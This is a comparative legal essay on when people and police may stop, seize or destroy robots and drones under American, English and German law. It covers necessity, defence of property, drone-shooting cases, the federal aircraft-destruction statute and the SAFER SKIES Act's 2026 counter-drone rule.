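In England and most American states, a stranger who has the right to stop a robot from crushing a pedestrian has no legal duty to do so. The escalator riders in Massachusetts who passed a dying man near the stop button probably had no legal duty to press it. People who created the danger, or who have a special responsibility for the victim or the machine, may have a duty to act. Vermont is one of the few states with a general duty to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger, and the maximum fine for failing to do so is $100.

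Germany and France go much further. In Germany, a person who fails to give necessary help in an accident or emergency can be jailed for up to a year. In France, the maximum for failing to help a person in danger is normally five years. Neither country requires people to put themselves in serious danger, but a passer-by who could safely press the robot's stop button and chooses not to may be committing a crime.

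### Changing the facts at the wall

On 31 August 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago, and the company blamed a "deployment error", according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Nobody was in imminent danger, so nobody could have relied on self-defence to justify smashing a robot. Blocking a person's way in one direction is not false imprisonment either, under the rules reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Restatement 2d on Torts*.

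Under American law, gently pushing robots aside to get past would rarely lead to a claim. But if the robots are blocking a fire exit during a fire or forcing a wheelchair user into fast traffic, they endanger people, and a passer-by may use whatever force is needed to clear the way.

If the robot has already stopped and the pedestrian is free, breaking it is revenge. The passer-by might reasonably worry that the machine will start again, but they can prevent further harm by moving the pedestrian away, pressing the stop button or tipping the robot onto its side. If the robot has stopped but is still trapping the pedestrian's leg, the harm is continuing, so the passer-by may move the robot or, if necessary, take it apart.

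The hardest variation is one where breaking the robot would start a fire. Lithium batteries can burn fiercely when punctured, and Zhu and colleagues cite a delivery robot that burned outside a student union in 2018. The robot's value still hardly matters, but a fire could injure the pedestrian trapped beside the battery and anyone nearby. A passer-by who knows the risk should try lifting or dragging the robot before breaking it.

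Courts judge self-defence on the facts as the defender believed them to be, so someone who does not know about the battery is in a better legal position. Someone who knows about it and stabs the casing anyway could be charged in England with arson endangering life. Belief in the owner's consent is no defence to that charge, but self-defence and necessity would remain available. If the pedestrian can't breathe and there is no other way to free them, the passer-by may be justified in risking the fire, but should get everyone else to move back first.

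## Machines that trespass, damage property or film

Suppose the delivery robot, worth €6,000, misses the pedestrian and rolls towards a street musician's amplifiers, worth €3,000. Nobody is in danger, but the musician can't lift the robot or find a stop button, and can save the amplifiers only by breaking it. Both prices are now legally relevant, though they hardly mattered when the robot was crushing somebody.

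### Weighing the robot against the amplifiers

In the United States, people may damage someone else's machine to protect their own land or goods if they reasonably believe this is necessary. The harm they do must also be "not unreasonable as compared with the harm threatened", according to the Restatement of Torts, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Man arrested for shooting down a neighbor's drone*. A passer-by protecting someone else's property would have to rely on section 263 of the Restatement instead, which requires a threat of serious harm.

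Froomkin and Colangelo, in their post for The Volokh Conspiracy, treat this comparison largely as a cost-benefit calculation. Defenders generally may not do more harm than the threatened property is worth, though courts allow for haste and poor information. The musician knows what the amplifiers cost but has only seconds to guess the price of an unfamiliar robot. If courts go by appearances, the fancier a drone looks, the less right anyone has to damage it, as Froomkin told GE. He and Colangelo worry that manufacturers will respond by making cheap robots look expensive.

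German law has separate rules for damaging a thing that causes the danger and damaging an unrelated thing. Section 228 of the Civil Code, which LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* reproduces in English, covers the runaway robot. It rules out only disproportionate damage, so the damage to the robot may be somewhat greater than the loss it prevents. The section applies even if the owner is not at fault. But if the musician caused the danger, perhaps by throwing a coat over the robot's sensors, he or she must pay for the damage.

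Suppose the musician stops the runaway by shoving a parked robot of the same model into its path. The parked robot is not the source of the danger, so section 904 applies. Its owner has to tolerate the damage only if the threatened loss is far greater, and can then claim compensation. Doubtful cases therefore tend to favour the defender under section 228 but the owner under section 904.

In England, a musician charged with criminal damage could rely on section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971 if they acted to protect their own or someone else's property, believing that it needed immediate protection and that their method was reasonable in the circumstances. These beliefs only have to be honest. The section does not require the protected property to be worth more than the damaged property, but a jury may doubt that anyone honestly thought it reasonable to wreck a €6,000 robot to save a €20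 microphone stand.

The table assumes that nothing milder would save the amplifiers.

| Rule | Destroying a €6,000 robot | Breaking a €400 wheel |
|---|---|---|
| American Restatement | Probably unlawful, unless the robot looked much cheaper | Lawful |
| German section 228 (the runaway robot) | Arguable, at twice the threatened loss | Lawful |
| German section 904 (the parked robot) | Unlawful | Probably lawful, with compensation |
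| English section 5 (criminal charges only) | Lawful if the musician honestly thought it reasonable | Lawful on the same condition |

These answers also assume that the robot is certain to hit the amplifiers. If the chance of a collision is only one in three, the expected loss is €1,000, and the case for destroying the robot looks weak even under German law.

English judges do not apply section 5 when the link between the damage and the property being protected is too remote. In *R v Hill and Hall* (1988), protesters had planned to cut the fence of an American naval base in Wales, hoping to help get the base closed so that it would no longer attract a Soviet nuclear strike on their homes. The Court of Appeal held that cutting the fence was too remote from protecting their homes. Someone who smashes a parked robot because its fleet might damage their garden next month would face the same objection.

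Section 5 doesn't protect the musician from a civil claim by the robot's owner. In *Cresswell v Sirl* (1947), where a man had shot a dog that was worrying sheep, the Court of Appeal required a defender to show that there was no other practicable way to stop the attack, or that it was reasonable to think so. The musician could therefore be acquitted and still have to pay the owner damages, as can happen with mistaken self-defence.

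The German distinction suits machines well, because the owner of a dangerous robot bears more of the risk than someone whose property is merely nearby. It is harder to apply to machines that depend on other equipment. If the quickest way to stop a robot is to smash the neighbour's Wi-Fi router, a court would have to decide whether the router is part of the danger. It probably is if the neighbour is using it to steer the robot, but probably not if the robot has only joined the network.

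### Keeping the machine until somebody pays

If a drone crashes through a greenhouse roof, the gardener may want to keep it until its owner pays for the glass, because the owner may otherwise be impossible to find. *Tatort Lufthoheit* (Bock and Mikolajewski, 2025) cites German government figures on 206 unauthorised drone flights over army barracks between 2020 and September 2023. The authorities identified the pilots in only eight cases, and a gardener is unlikely to have more success.

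Under an old common-law remedy called distress damage feasant, a landowner could seize a thing that was doing damage on the land and hold it until its owner paid. Landowners usually used it on cattle, but in 1853 an English court applied the rule to a railway locomotive. Froomkin and Colangelo raise the possibility of using it against a trespassing autonomous car. In *Arthur v Anker* (1995), however, the Court of Appeal refused to apply it to a badly parked car that had done no actual damage. Clamping or towing a car on private land without lawful authority has since become a crime in England and Wales.

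Under American law, a person has a stronger claim to seize a machine that is damaging their property than to keep it afterwards. According to a comment in the *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts*, a person may sometimes use force to take possession of a thing for a sufficiently important purpose. Stopping a robot that is ploughing up a lawn should qualify. Once the robot is off and harmless, that purpose no longer applies, and refusing to return it on request may be conversion.

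The machine's owner may also have a right to enter the land to retrieve it. A court considered this right in *Shehyn v. United States*, a dispute about a couple who had gone onto a parking lot to get their cat. Owners who use the right must generally pay for any harm they do in the process. They lose it if the machine is there because of their own wrongdoing or negligence, so a company whose badly maintained robot drove into a garden may need permission to enter.

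German law is much more favourable to the gardener. Under section 273 of the Civil Code, a person who must return an object may keep it until the owner pays for the damage it caused them, unless they obtained it through a deliberate wrong. The owner can get it back sooner by providing security.

Section 229 covers a machine that is about to leave. It allows someone to seize a thing if the authorities can't help in time and the claim would otherwise become much harder to enforce. The person must then ask a court for an attachment order, and must return the machine at once if the court refuses. Anyone who seizes a machine in the mistaken belief that these conditions are met must pay damages, even if the mistake was not careless. A claim against a known and solvent company is rarely in danger, so a gardener should look for the owner's name on a robot before locking it up.

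### Drones that only fly over

Most disputes about drones involve no damage. Under the Restatement, an overflight is a trespass only if the aircraft enters the "immediate reaches" of the airspace next to the land and substantially interferes with the land's use. If either condition is missing, the landowner has no intrusion to repel. Crewed aircraft that follow the federal rules, which usually means staying at 500 feet or higher, do not trespass, but nobody has settled the equivalent height for drones. England's Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally bars trespass claims over flights at a reasonable height that comply with aviation rules.

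Froomkin and Colangelo think that trespass alone never justifies shooting down a drone. In a town, the shot or the falling drone could hit a neighbour. In open country that risk may be negligible, but the drone is almost always worth more than the damages for a harmless trespass, which are usually small. The same reasoning applies to robots on the ground. If a delivery robot trespasses by cutting across the corner of a lawn, the householder may push it back onto the pavement but may not smash it.

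### Drones that film

Froomkin and Colangelo would allow much more force against a drone that seems to be spying. They argue that the victim can't put a price on the loss of privacy, partly because nobody on the ground knows what the operator will do with the pictures. The drone will be gone before a court can act, and the harm is hard to undo. They conclude that, until drones become familiar, violent self-help may be reasonable even when the threat to privacy is slight or imaginary, provided the risk to bystanders is small.

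However, Ryan Calo's remark that tort law "frowns on self-help", reported by Stanford CIS, weighs against disabling a drone that only films, because it poses no physical threat. Froomkin's *Drone Debate* describes a Wall Street Journal debate in which he argued that drones should need the inhabitants' consent to fly over private property, while Calo wanted to allow overflights to encourage innovation.

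Calo's view is the safer guide to what an American court would do, and there are good reasons to prefer it as policy too. Drones usually carry a camera to help the pilot steer, so seeing a camera is little proof that the pilot is spying. Shooting down a drone can stop further filming, but many drones send their pictures to the pilot as they fly, so the pilot may already have seen what the shooter wanted to keep private.

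Froomkin and Colangelo's argument is strongest when a drone keeps watching someone after a warning and nobody else is at risk. A court in the German town of Riesa considered a case like this in 2019. A man was in his garden with his wife and young children when a drone began to follow his wife. High hedges hid the garden from the street and also hid the pilot, who was standing at a neighbouring property. According to Pinsent Masons, the man shouted a warning and then destroyed the drone with an air rifle.

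The court acquitted him under section 228. It treated the invasion of the family's privacy, together with the low flight over their land, as a danger coming from the drone. It found that the family could not reasonably be expected to put a roof over the garden instead, and that nothing less harmful would have reached the drone, so destroying a machine worth €1,500 was proportionate.

This was a local court's decision, and the facts were unusually favorable to the shooter. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Thuringia (TLfDI) warned in *Private Kameradrohne über fremdem Privatgrundstück verletzt Privatsphäre* (2019) against applying it to other situations, because shots into the air can endanger others. Igor Barabash, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought that in a comparable case a court would normally expect people to try something milder, such as moving away. That seems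 a lot to ask of a family in its own garden, but it is reasonable if the alternative is a bullet landing in someone else's garden.

People should go to court when there is time. In 2015 a court in Potsdam ordered a drone pilot to stop flying over a garden where a resident was sunbathing, with a fine of up to €250,000 for disobeying. In early 2026 a Munich resident failed to get a court to ban a drone flight, according to Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Drohnenflug über Dachgeschosswohnung* (2026). A building company had put up a notice eight or nine days before using the drone to measure the roof, and had promised to obscure personal details in the pictures.

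English law would give the Riesa father a weaker defence. Section 5 protects property and rights over land, but not privacy as such, so he would have to argue that he was defending his rights over the garden. That would be difficult if the drone was flying at a lawful height.

### Making harmless machines recognisable

Froomkin and Colangelo would require robots to have lights, markings and registered numbers. They would also ban armed robots in the United States, so that a person frightened by a robot could rule out that it is armed. The markings would show whether a robot has a camera or can record sound or Wi-Fi signals. Drones would also carry a radio chip that people could read from the ground, because they can't read a number plate on a small object in the dark.

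They also suggest a legal incentive. If an owner formally declared a robot harmless, a court would start by presuming that an attack on it was unreasonable. A false declaration would count as fraud or worse. They recognise that even a few liars could ruin this system, because people would have good reason to distrust every declaration.

Part of this has happened. Most drones that need registration in the United States must now broadcast an identification number and the location of their controls. The public can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a name. The broadcast doesn't reveal whether the drone is filming, which is what the person in the garden most wants to know. Some researchers now propose similar identifiers for AI agents.

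Registration has not ended disputes over drones in Germany either. The country had about 797,000 registered drone operators in 2025, up from 357,000 in 2021, according to Landesdirektion Sachsen's *Drohnenflüge über Dorf und Stadt* (2026). Over a similar period, complaints to the authority in Saxony rose by 50%. More drones will lead to more complaints, and registration may still make them easier to resolve.

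### What happened to people who shot drones

In *Joe v McBay* (2015), an early American case, a small-claims court in rural California awarded $850 to the owner of a drone that a neighbour had told his son to shoot down. The neighbours disagreed about whose land the drone was over, but the judge found the shooting unreasonable either way. Froomkin's *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015) argues that the location should matter. Froomkin would hold the shooter liable if the drone was not over the shooter's property, but if it was trespassing he would also consider what the shooter reasonably thought it was doing and who else the shot endangered.

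The best-known case arose the same summer in Hillview, Kentucky. William Merideth shot David Boggs's drone with a shotgun, claiming that it had trespassed and invaded his privacy. Boggs said it was flying at about 200 feet. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges and said that Merideth "had a right to shoot" (Lillian, 2017, *Case Dismissed for Kentucky Drone Shooter*).

Boggs then sued in federal court for $1,500 and a declaration that landowners can't shoot at drones in federal airspace, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge tosses suit against property owner who shot down hovering drone*. The judge dismissed the case in 2017 because it belonged in a state court. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Lawsuit Against the Drone Slayer Tossed by Federal Judge* (2017), the judge reasoned that Boggs had an ordinary claim for trespass to chattels, and that federal airspace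 would matter only if Merideth argued that he was defending his property. The federal court never decided whether Merideth had a right to shoot the drone, although people sometimes cite *Boggs v. Merideth* as a victory for that right.

Later shooters have fared worse. In 2020 Minnesota prosecutors charged a man named Winters with criminal damage and recklessly firing a weapon within city limits, according to Above the Law's *Is It Illegal to Shoot Down a Drone?* (2020). In Florida in 2021, Wendell Goney shot down a drone that sheriff's deputies were using to search a neighbouring property after a burglary. He received four years in federal prison for possessing a gun as a convicted felon, not for shooting the drone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Multi-Convicted Felon Sentenced To Four Years In Federal Prison*.

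In June 2024, Dennis Winn, a 72-year-old in Florida, fired a pistol at a drone that he thought was watching him. The drone was making practice deliveries for Walmart. Children were playing nearby, according to WTSP's *Florida man who shot down Walmart drone ordered to pay $5,000*. Flying's *Florida Man Arrested on Charges of Shooting Walmart Delivery Drone* put the damage at about $2,500. Winn faced state charges and reached a plea agreement.

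In 2025, someone in Maine shot a bullet through a drone whose pilot was looking for two missing beagles. Weeks later, someone shot at the same pilot's drone in another town and missed, according to DroneXL (2025).

The drones in Maine and the two in Florida were looking for dogs, helping the police and practising deliveries. These are only a few cases, but they are a problem for Froomkin and Colangelo's broad privilege. If courts excuse anyone who disables a drone because they reasonably fear it is spying, and people on the ground can't tell a spy drone from a delivery drone, the owners of harmless drones will bear much of the cost.

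### The federal crime of destroying an aircraft

Shooting a drone in the United States may also be a federal crime. Section 32 of Title 18 of the United States Code applies to anyone who "willfully" damages, destroys or disables certain aircraft. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to the text in TRAC's *Destruction of aircraft or aircraft facilities*. Congress passed the original version in 1956, the year after a bomb destroyed an airliner over Colorado and killed all 44 people on board.

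According to Popular Science's *It Is A Federal Crime To Shoot Down A Drone, Says FAA*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed in 2016 that it considers drones to be covered. The chapter's wording supports this, since it defines an aircraft as any contrivance "invented, used, or designed to navigate, fly, or travel in the air". The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2018) also lists a separate offence in the chapter called "Unsafe operation of unmanned aircraft", which suggests that Congress thinks of drones as a kind of aircraft.

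A defence lawyer could still argue that section 32 does not cover a particular drone. The section covers aircraft in the "special aircraft jurisdiction of the United States", which means aircraft in flight. Federal law defines a flight as starting when the external doors close after boarding, and a drone has no doors or passengers. The section also covers civil aircraft used in interstate or foreign air commerce. A Walmart delivery drone fits that description better than a hobbyist's drone over a back garden, although the legal definition of air commerce is broad.

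Prosecutors rarely use section 32. According to TRAC, they brought six cases and obtained two convictions in the 2026 fiscal year up to March, counting aircraft of every kind. State charges such as criminal mischief are easier to prove and carry more realistic penalties for breaking a $2,500 machine.

If prosecutors did charge a landowner under section 32, a state tort privilege would not be enough, because a state cannot excuse a federal crime. The landowner would need a federal defence, and section 32 doesn't mention one. The word "willfully" might help, because in criminal statutes it often means that the defendant knew the act was unlawful. Someone who sincerely believed they had a right to shoot could argue that they lacked the necessary intent, though that argument gets weaker each time the FAA publicises its position.

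Courts sometimes recognise defences that a statute does not mention. But in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court said it was an open question whether federal courts can ever recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not provided.

The closest comparison may be the Ninth Circuit's *Christy v. Hodel* (1988). In July 1982, Richard Christy was grazing 1,700 sheep beside Glacier National Park in Montana when grizzly bears began attacking them every night. His herder lit fires and fired into the air, with limited success, and a government trapper set snares. After losing about 20 sheep, worth at least $1,200, Christy shot a bear as it approached the flock. Because the Endangered Species Act protects grizzlies, he ended up with a $2,500 penalty.

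Christy argued that the Constitution gave him a right to defend his property. The court disagreed. Congress had written a defence for people who kill a protected animal to save themselves or others, but not for people protecting property. The court added that owners could still fence bears out, drive them away harmlessly or ask officials to deal with them.

Christy had a much stronger case than most people who shoot drones, because he had already lost animals, tried milder methods and involved the authorities. If he had no right to shoot, a federal court seems unlikely to give one to someone annoyed by a drone above the patio. The court's point about alternatives also applies, since a person can go indoors, film the drone or call the police.

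The comparison is imperfect, though, because the court drew its conclusion from a statute that included one defence and omitted another, whereas section 32 includes none. Congress may have wanted no exceptions, or it may not have thought about landowners because it was concerned with bombs on airliners. Christy also relied on the Constitution, so the court did not have to decide whether an ordinary common-law privilege survives a federal criminal statute.

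When the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Christy's appeal in 1989, Justice Byron White dissented. He suggested that forbidding owners to resist the loss of their property might amount to the government taking it, and compared the rule to a law barring grocers from chasing people who walked off with food.

Defence of a person probably excuses a violation of section 32, but defence of property or privacy probably does not. A court would surely acquit a parent who knocked down a drone about to hit a child, whether through self-defence, necessity or the word "willfully" in the statute. A landowner who shoots a drone because it is filming could defeat the drone owner's civil suit in state court and still be guilty of a federal felony. Even the government has not relied on an unwritten privilege, since Congress has passed statutes that exempt certain officials from section 32 when they bring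 down dangerous drones.

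## Government powers against drones in the United States

Police officers, like homeowners, can commit the federal crime of destroying an aircraft by shooting down a drone. Intercepting a drone's control signals to find its pilot may also be wiretapping, and sending it new commands may be computer intrusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Some of these laws exempt lawfully authorised police work, but police still need a source of that authority. Congress has therefore passed statutes that let particular agencies act against drones despite the criminal law.

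### How Congress sets the criminal law aside

These statutes open with the word "notwithstanding" and a list of laws. The officials they name may take certain actions against a drone even if a listed law would normally forbid it. The list usually covers aircraft piracy, destroying aircraft, computer intrusion, interfering with satellites, wiretapping, and recording data that shows a signal's origin and destination.

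Laws not on the list still apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that jamming may also violate laws on communication lines and stations, which the list omits. An officer who jammed a frequency that the Army was also using might have to argue that the interference was accidental.

The military used to have much wider protection. An earlier text of the U.S. Code exempted its actions against drones from "any provision of title 18", the main federal criminal code. In December 2025 Congress replaced those words with the usual list of specific laws. A list is better because it makes Congress decide which crimes stopping a drone might involve, although Congress can forget one.

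The main statutes permit the same six actions. The last column of the table shows which certificate a state or local officer needs under a rule issued in July 2026.

| Action | Example | Crime it might otherwise be | Certificate for local officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Intercepting control signals to locate the pilot | Wiretapping | Detection and warning |
| Warn the operator | Sending a message to the pilot's controller | Possibly computer intrusion | Detection and warning |
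| Disrupt control | Jamming the radio link | Computer intrusion, satellite interference | Mitigation |
| Take control | Sending commands that make the drone land | Computer intrusion, aircraft piracy | Mitigation |
| Confiscate | Picking up a drone that has landed | Usually none | Detection and warning |
| Disable, damage or destroy | Shooting the drone down | Destroying an aircraft | Mitigation |

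Congress used the same clause for the CIA in the U.S. Code's *Authority regarding unmanned aircraft systems*. It also gave the Energy Department its own drone provision in the Code, limited to nuclear-weapons sites and national security laboratories.

### What federal agencies may do

The military's power comes from section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets service members, civilian staff and trained contractors act against a drone that threatens certain sites, such as those for nuclear weapons or missile defence. Other bases can qualify if they are closed to the general public and the Secretary of Defense certifies that they are critical to national defence.

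The Secretary defines what counts as a threat, after consulting the Secretary of Transportation. The military's guidance must give due consideration to limiting injuries and property damage and, when practicable, to warning the drone's operator first. People who suffer damage or injury can claim compensation under existing federal claims laws. The power expires on 31 December 2030.

The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice have a similar power to act against drones under section 124n of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. When Congress created this power in 2018, it applied only to threats to high-risk facilities and assets connected with work such as guarding the President or running federal prisons. Since December 2025, the departments have also been able to act when necessary to "enforce the law" or "protect the public".

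The more convincing reading is that these new purposes do not have to relate to a covered facility. The clause on when the power expires lists covered facilities, protecting the public and enforcing the law separately, and the Congressional Research Service also treats them as separate grounds. A drone owner could still argue the opposite, because the sentence containing the new purposes ends by mentioning a covered facility.

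Congress made this power temporary and extended it nine times between December 2022 and March 2025, once for about five weeks, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The power then expired when the government shut down in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). A federal agent who jammed a drone during such a lapse would have had no more protection from criminal law than anyone else.

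Under the enacted text, the renewed federal power lasts until 30 September 2031, not through 2028 as Route Fifty reports. The new state and local power lasts until 31 December 2031.

### The SAFER SKIES Act

Federal teams could not protect everyone who wanted help. *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Local officers could join FBI task forces as federal deputies, but they could not lawfully bring down a drone on their own authority.

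The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, gave state, local, Tribal and territorial police and prison agencies their own power to act against drones. It exempts their use of that power from the same federal criminal laws and from state and local laws, so a city ordinance against firing weapons can't make an authorised takedown illegal.

The local power is narrower than the federal one. Officers may use it only against a credible threat to people, property, large events, critical infrastructure or prisons. They can't bring a drone down merely because its pilot failed to register it, whereas a federal agent might try to justify that as enforcing the law. Local agencies must also use approved equipment, and only FBI-certified officers may disrupt, take over or destroy a drone.

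The Act lets police spend certain federal grants on approved equipment. It also adds up to five years to the maximum sentence for using a drone to help commit another felony.

### The July 2026 rule, step by step

The Act gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments 180 days to write detailed regulations. They released an interim rule on 1 July 2026, about two weeks late and nearly three weeks into the football World Cup. The rule took effect immediately, and the public could comment only afterwards. By 20 June, federal agencies had already recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*.

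The Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124* sets out what a sheriff's office must do if it wants to protect a county fair from drones. Homeland Security's regulations duplicate it.

The office needs a written policy that its lawyer has reviewed, a senior official to approve operations, and trained people. Officers can get the detection and warning certificate through an online course and test. The mitigation certificate requires a two-week residential course at the FBI's training centre in Huntsville, Alabama, or a shorter one for officers who will work only at prisons. An officer who mitigates a drone must also hold an ordinary drone pilot's licence and must personally give the command, rather than supervise an uncertified colleague who gives it.

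The government keeps one list of approved types of counter-drone technology and another of specific approved products. Once the second list includes products of a given type, agencies must choose from those. Until then, they may use any product of an approved type if the officer has the required certificate and has completed the manufacturer's training.

The sheriff's office must notify the federal government by 2 August, 30 days before the fair, or as early as it can if that is not feasible. By 25 August it must submit an operations plan that covers risks to other aircraft and to people on the ground. The senior official signs the plan, and a lawyer certifies it. A plan can normally last 30 days, but one for a fixed site such as a prison can last a year. The Justice and Homeland Security departments do not have to approve any of this, but the office must coordinate with the FAA and get permission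 from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for any equipment that transmits radio signals. Either agency could cause a delay.

A certified officer must decide whether a drone is a credible threat. It is one if a reasonable person with the officer's training would conclude that it poses an "articulable risk", meaning a risk the officer can explain. Relevant signs include flying in restricted airspace, ignoring warnings or carrying an unusual attachment. Earlier drone flights at the same place are not enough by themselves, because the officer needs evidence that this particular drone is a risk now. The officer may not treat activity that the First Amendment protects, such as lawful protest, as a sign of risk.

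A lost hobbyist could meet this fairly low threshold. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a man in Houston who faced charges after trying to film a church. The proportionality requirement gives such pilots more protection. The officer must use the least disruptive method that will work and should first warn the pilot if there is time. The officer must not bring the drone down if doing so would endanger the public more than leaving it alone.

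A sheriff can order a certified officer to hold back, but can't order a drone takedown that the officer considers unjustified. The sheriff's office may not punish an officer who refuses in good faith. This is sensible because the sheriff may be under pressure from the fair's organisers and may know nothing about jammers.

The office must notify air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a mitigation system, or as soon as practicable, and again when the action ends. Both notices go through a contact point that the FAA has chosen. A full report is due within 48 hours. The office must tell the FBI and Homeland Security immediately if something goes wrong, such as an injury or interference with another aircraft.

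An agency or certified officer who knowingly skips required federal coordination, including notices, risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation or suspension of the power to act against drones. An agency that makes a first paperwork mistake in good faith and reports it will not be fined. The FBI can suspend certificates for other breaches, such as mishandling intercepted data.

The rule is less clear about whether an officer who breaks it can also be prosecuted. A violation does not automatically remove the Act's protection from criminal law, and the Attorney General is to decide whether an officer has gone outside the Act. That may settle federal prosecutions, which the Attorney General controls, but a state court hearing a drone owner's lawsuit would have no obvious reason to accept the Attorney General's view. The court might reasonably treat training, which the Act itself requires,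 differently from the 30-day notice, which only the rule requires. An officer who gave notice a day late should keep the Act's protection, but one who never took the training probably should not.

### Permission to use the radio spectrum

Jammers transmit radio signals, and everyone except the federal government generally needs the FCC's permission to transmit. The SAFER SKIES Act does not waive this requirement, as the FCC (2026) noted in an order on 2 July. Congress copied the Act's list of waived laws from a statute for federal agencies, which do not need FCC licences, and that probably explains the omission.

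The FCC acted the day after the interim rule came out. It gave local agencies broad temporary permission to use counter-drone systems and let manufacturers import and sell products on the approved list before they passed its normal equipment checks, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026). The FCC's *FACT SHEET* linked the speed of these steps to the Fourth of July weekend and the country's 250th anniversary.

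The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone actions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA objects that the FCC's bureaus, which are staff offices, claimed too much authority to act without a vote of the commissioners. It also argues that the bureaus departed from the commissioners' interpretation of jamming.

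These objections are technical, but jamming does risk interfering with other devices. Many drones use the same frequencies as home Wi-Fi, and a powerful jammer could also block nearby emergency calls. If CTIA wins, trained officers would keep their power under the Act but might not be allowed to use their jammers.

### Too few trained officers

By 1 July 2026 the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so only about one in 400 had an officer who could lawfully bring down a drone. At least 31 of the 46 had just one such officer, and so had no cover when that officer was away.

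On 6 October, 29 state governors asked the federal government for more places at the centre, regional courses and special training for prison staff (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Later that month the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a letter that also called the single training site a bottleneck (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). The rule already allows the Attorney General to open other sites.

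More training sites would help, but a small town is unlikely to need its own jammer. The rule lets a certified agency help one that has no certified officers, and a county or state can set up a shared team. Either arrangement would spread the skill more cheaply than sending an officer from every police department to train in Alabama.

On 9 November five federal departments, including Defense and Transportation, announced an agreement on using counter-drone technology without endangering other aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration launches US counter-drone safety strategy*. The agreement focuses on flight restrictions along the Mexican border and a safety assessment of the military's high-energy laser. A day earlier, security sources had confirmed that the military had deployed such a laser at President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate. The agreement does not give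 local police any new powers.

### A drone diving at a crowd

Suppose an officer at the county fair holds only the detection and warning certificate, and she sees on her screen a drone diving towards the crowd. If the drone is 200 metres away and flying at 20 metres a second, it will reach the crowd in ten seconds.

Under the DOJ and DHS interim final rule, a police officer without a mitigation certificate may warn a drone's pilot and tell people to run. If the pilot is nearby, the officer may also make an arrest and take the controller under ordinary police powers, which the rule does not change. The officer may not take "any other action that affects an unmanned aircraft in flight". The rule describes this ban as absolute, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it applies "even in an emergency". The officer is supposed to call a certified colleague or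 a federal team, though neither is likely to arrive within seconds.

A mitigation-certified person with approved equipment may act before coordinating with others if a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and there is no time to coordinate in advance. That person's office then has two hours to send the notifications it would normally have sent beforehand, and must still contact air traffic control promptly.

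If she is alone and knocks the drone down with a tent pole just before it hits someone, she has broken the rule, and the FBI could suspend her certificate. She probably doesn't risk the $100,000 fine, though, because it applies to people who have authority to mitigate drones but fail to coordinate, and she never had that authority.

She also lacks the SAFER SKIES Act's protection from the federal crime of destroying an aircraft, as would a parent who knocks down a drone about to hit a child. She would probably have the same defence as that parent, because the Act's training requirement limits a new power and nothing in the Act abolishes the much older right to defend people. A prosecutor could argue that Congress decided who may bring down drones and left her out. The court in *Christy v. Hodel*, the grizzly-bear case, used similar reasoning to reject a right to defend property. Even so,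 a jury seems very unlikely to convict her.

The result is still unsatisfactory because the rule forbids a partly trained officer to do what the law would probably excuse in an untrained bystander. An officer may hesitate if she follows her training, and she risks prosecution and discipline by her employer if she ignores it.

There is good reason for strict certification, because people often misjudge drones, as the Florida and Maine shootings show, and an officer might bring down a drone belonging to a news crew or another police force. The rule therefore requires reasonable efforts to check that the target is not an aircraft with permission to be there. Jamming can also disrupt other people's communications, and a disabled drone may fall on the crowd it was threatening. A general exception for emergencies could make the training requirement ineffective, because a frightened officer may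 see almost any low-flying drone as an emergency.

These reasons apply strongly to jammers, remote takeovers and guns, all of which can harm people far from the drone. They apply only weakly to a tent pole, because swatting a drone that is about to hit someone at full speed will rarely make it do more damage, and a pole doesn't interfere with anyone's phone. Yet the rule requires a mitigation certificate even to catch a drone by hand or with a net.

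The best solution would be a narrow exception allowing an officer with the online certificate to use a net, a pole or her hands, but not a gun or anything that transmits, against a drone that is about to injure someone. Under the Act, only officers whom the Attorney General has trained and certified may use force against a drone, but the Attorney General largely decides what the training covers. The FBI could therefore add a short lesson on this to the online course without waiting for Congress.

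### What infrastructure owners may do

The owner of a power station has none of these powers, even if a drone is hovering over its transformers. Private security teams worked at every American World Cup venue, but none had permission to interfere with a drone, according to Circuit Magazine, a trade publication for the security industry.

An owner cannot avoid this restriction by hiring specialists. Under the rule, contractors may not operate mitigation equipment for a local police force or decide whether a drone is a credible threat, even if a certified agency nominally sponsors them. The military, by contrast, can authorise trained contractors to bring down drones at its protected sites.

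Private prisons may be an exception. The Act defines "correctional agency" to include a company that runs a prison under contract with a state or local law enforcement agency. The company's guards therefore seem eligible for certification, although the rule's ban on contractors leaves some doubt.

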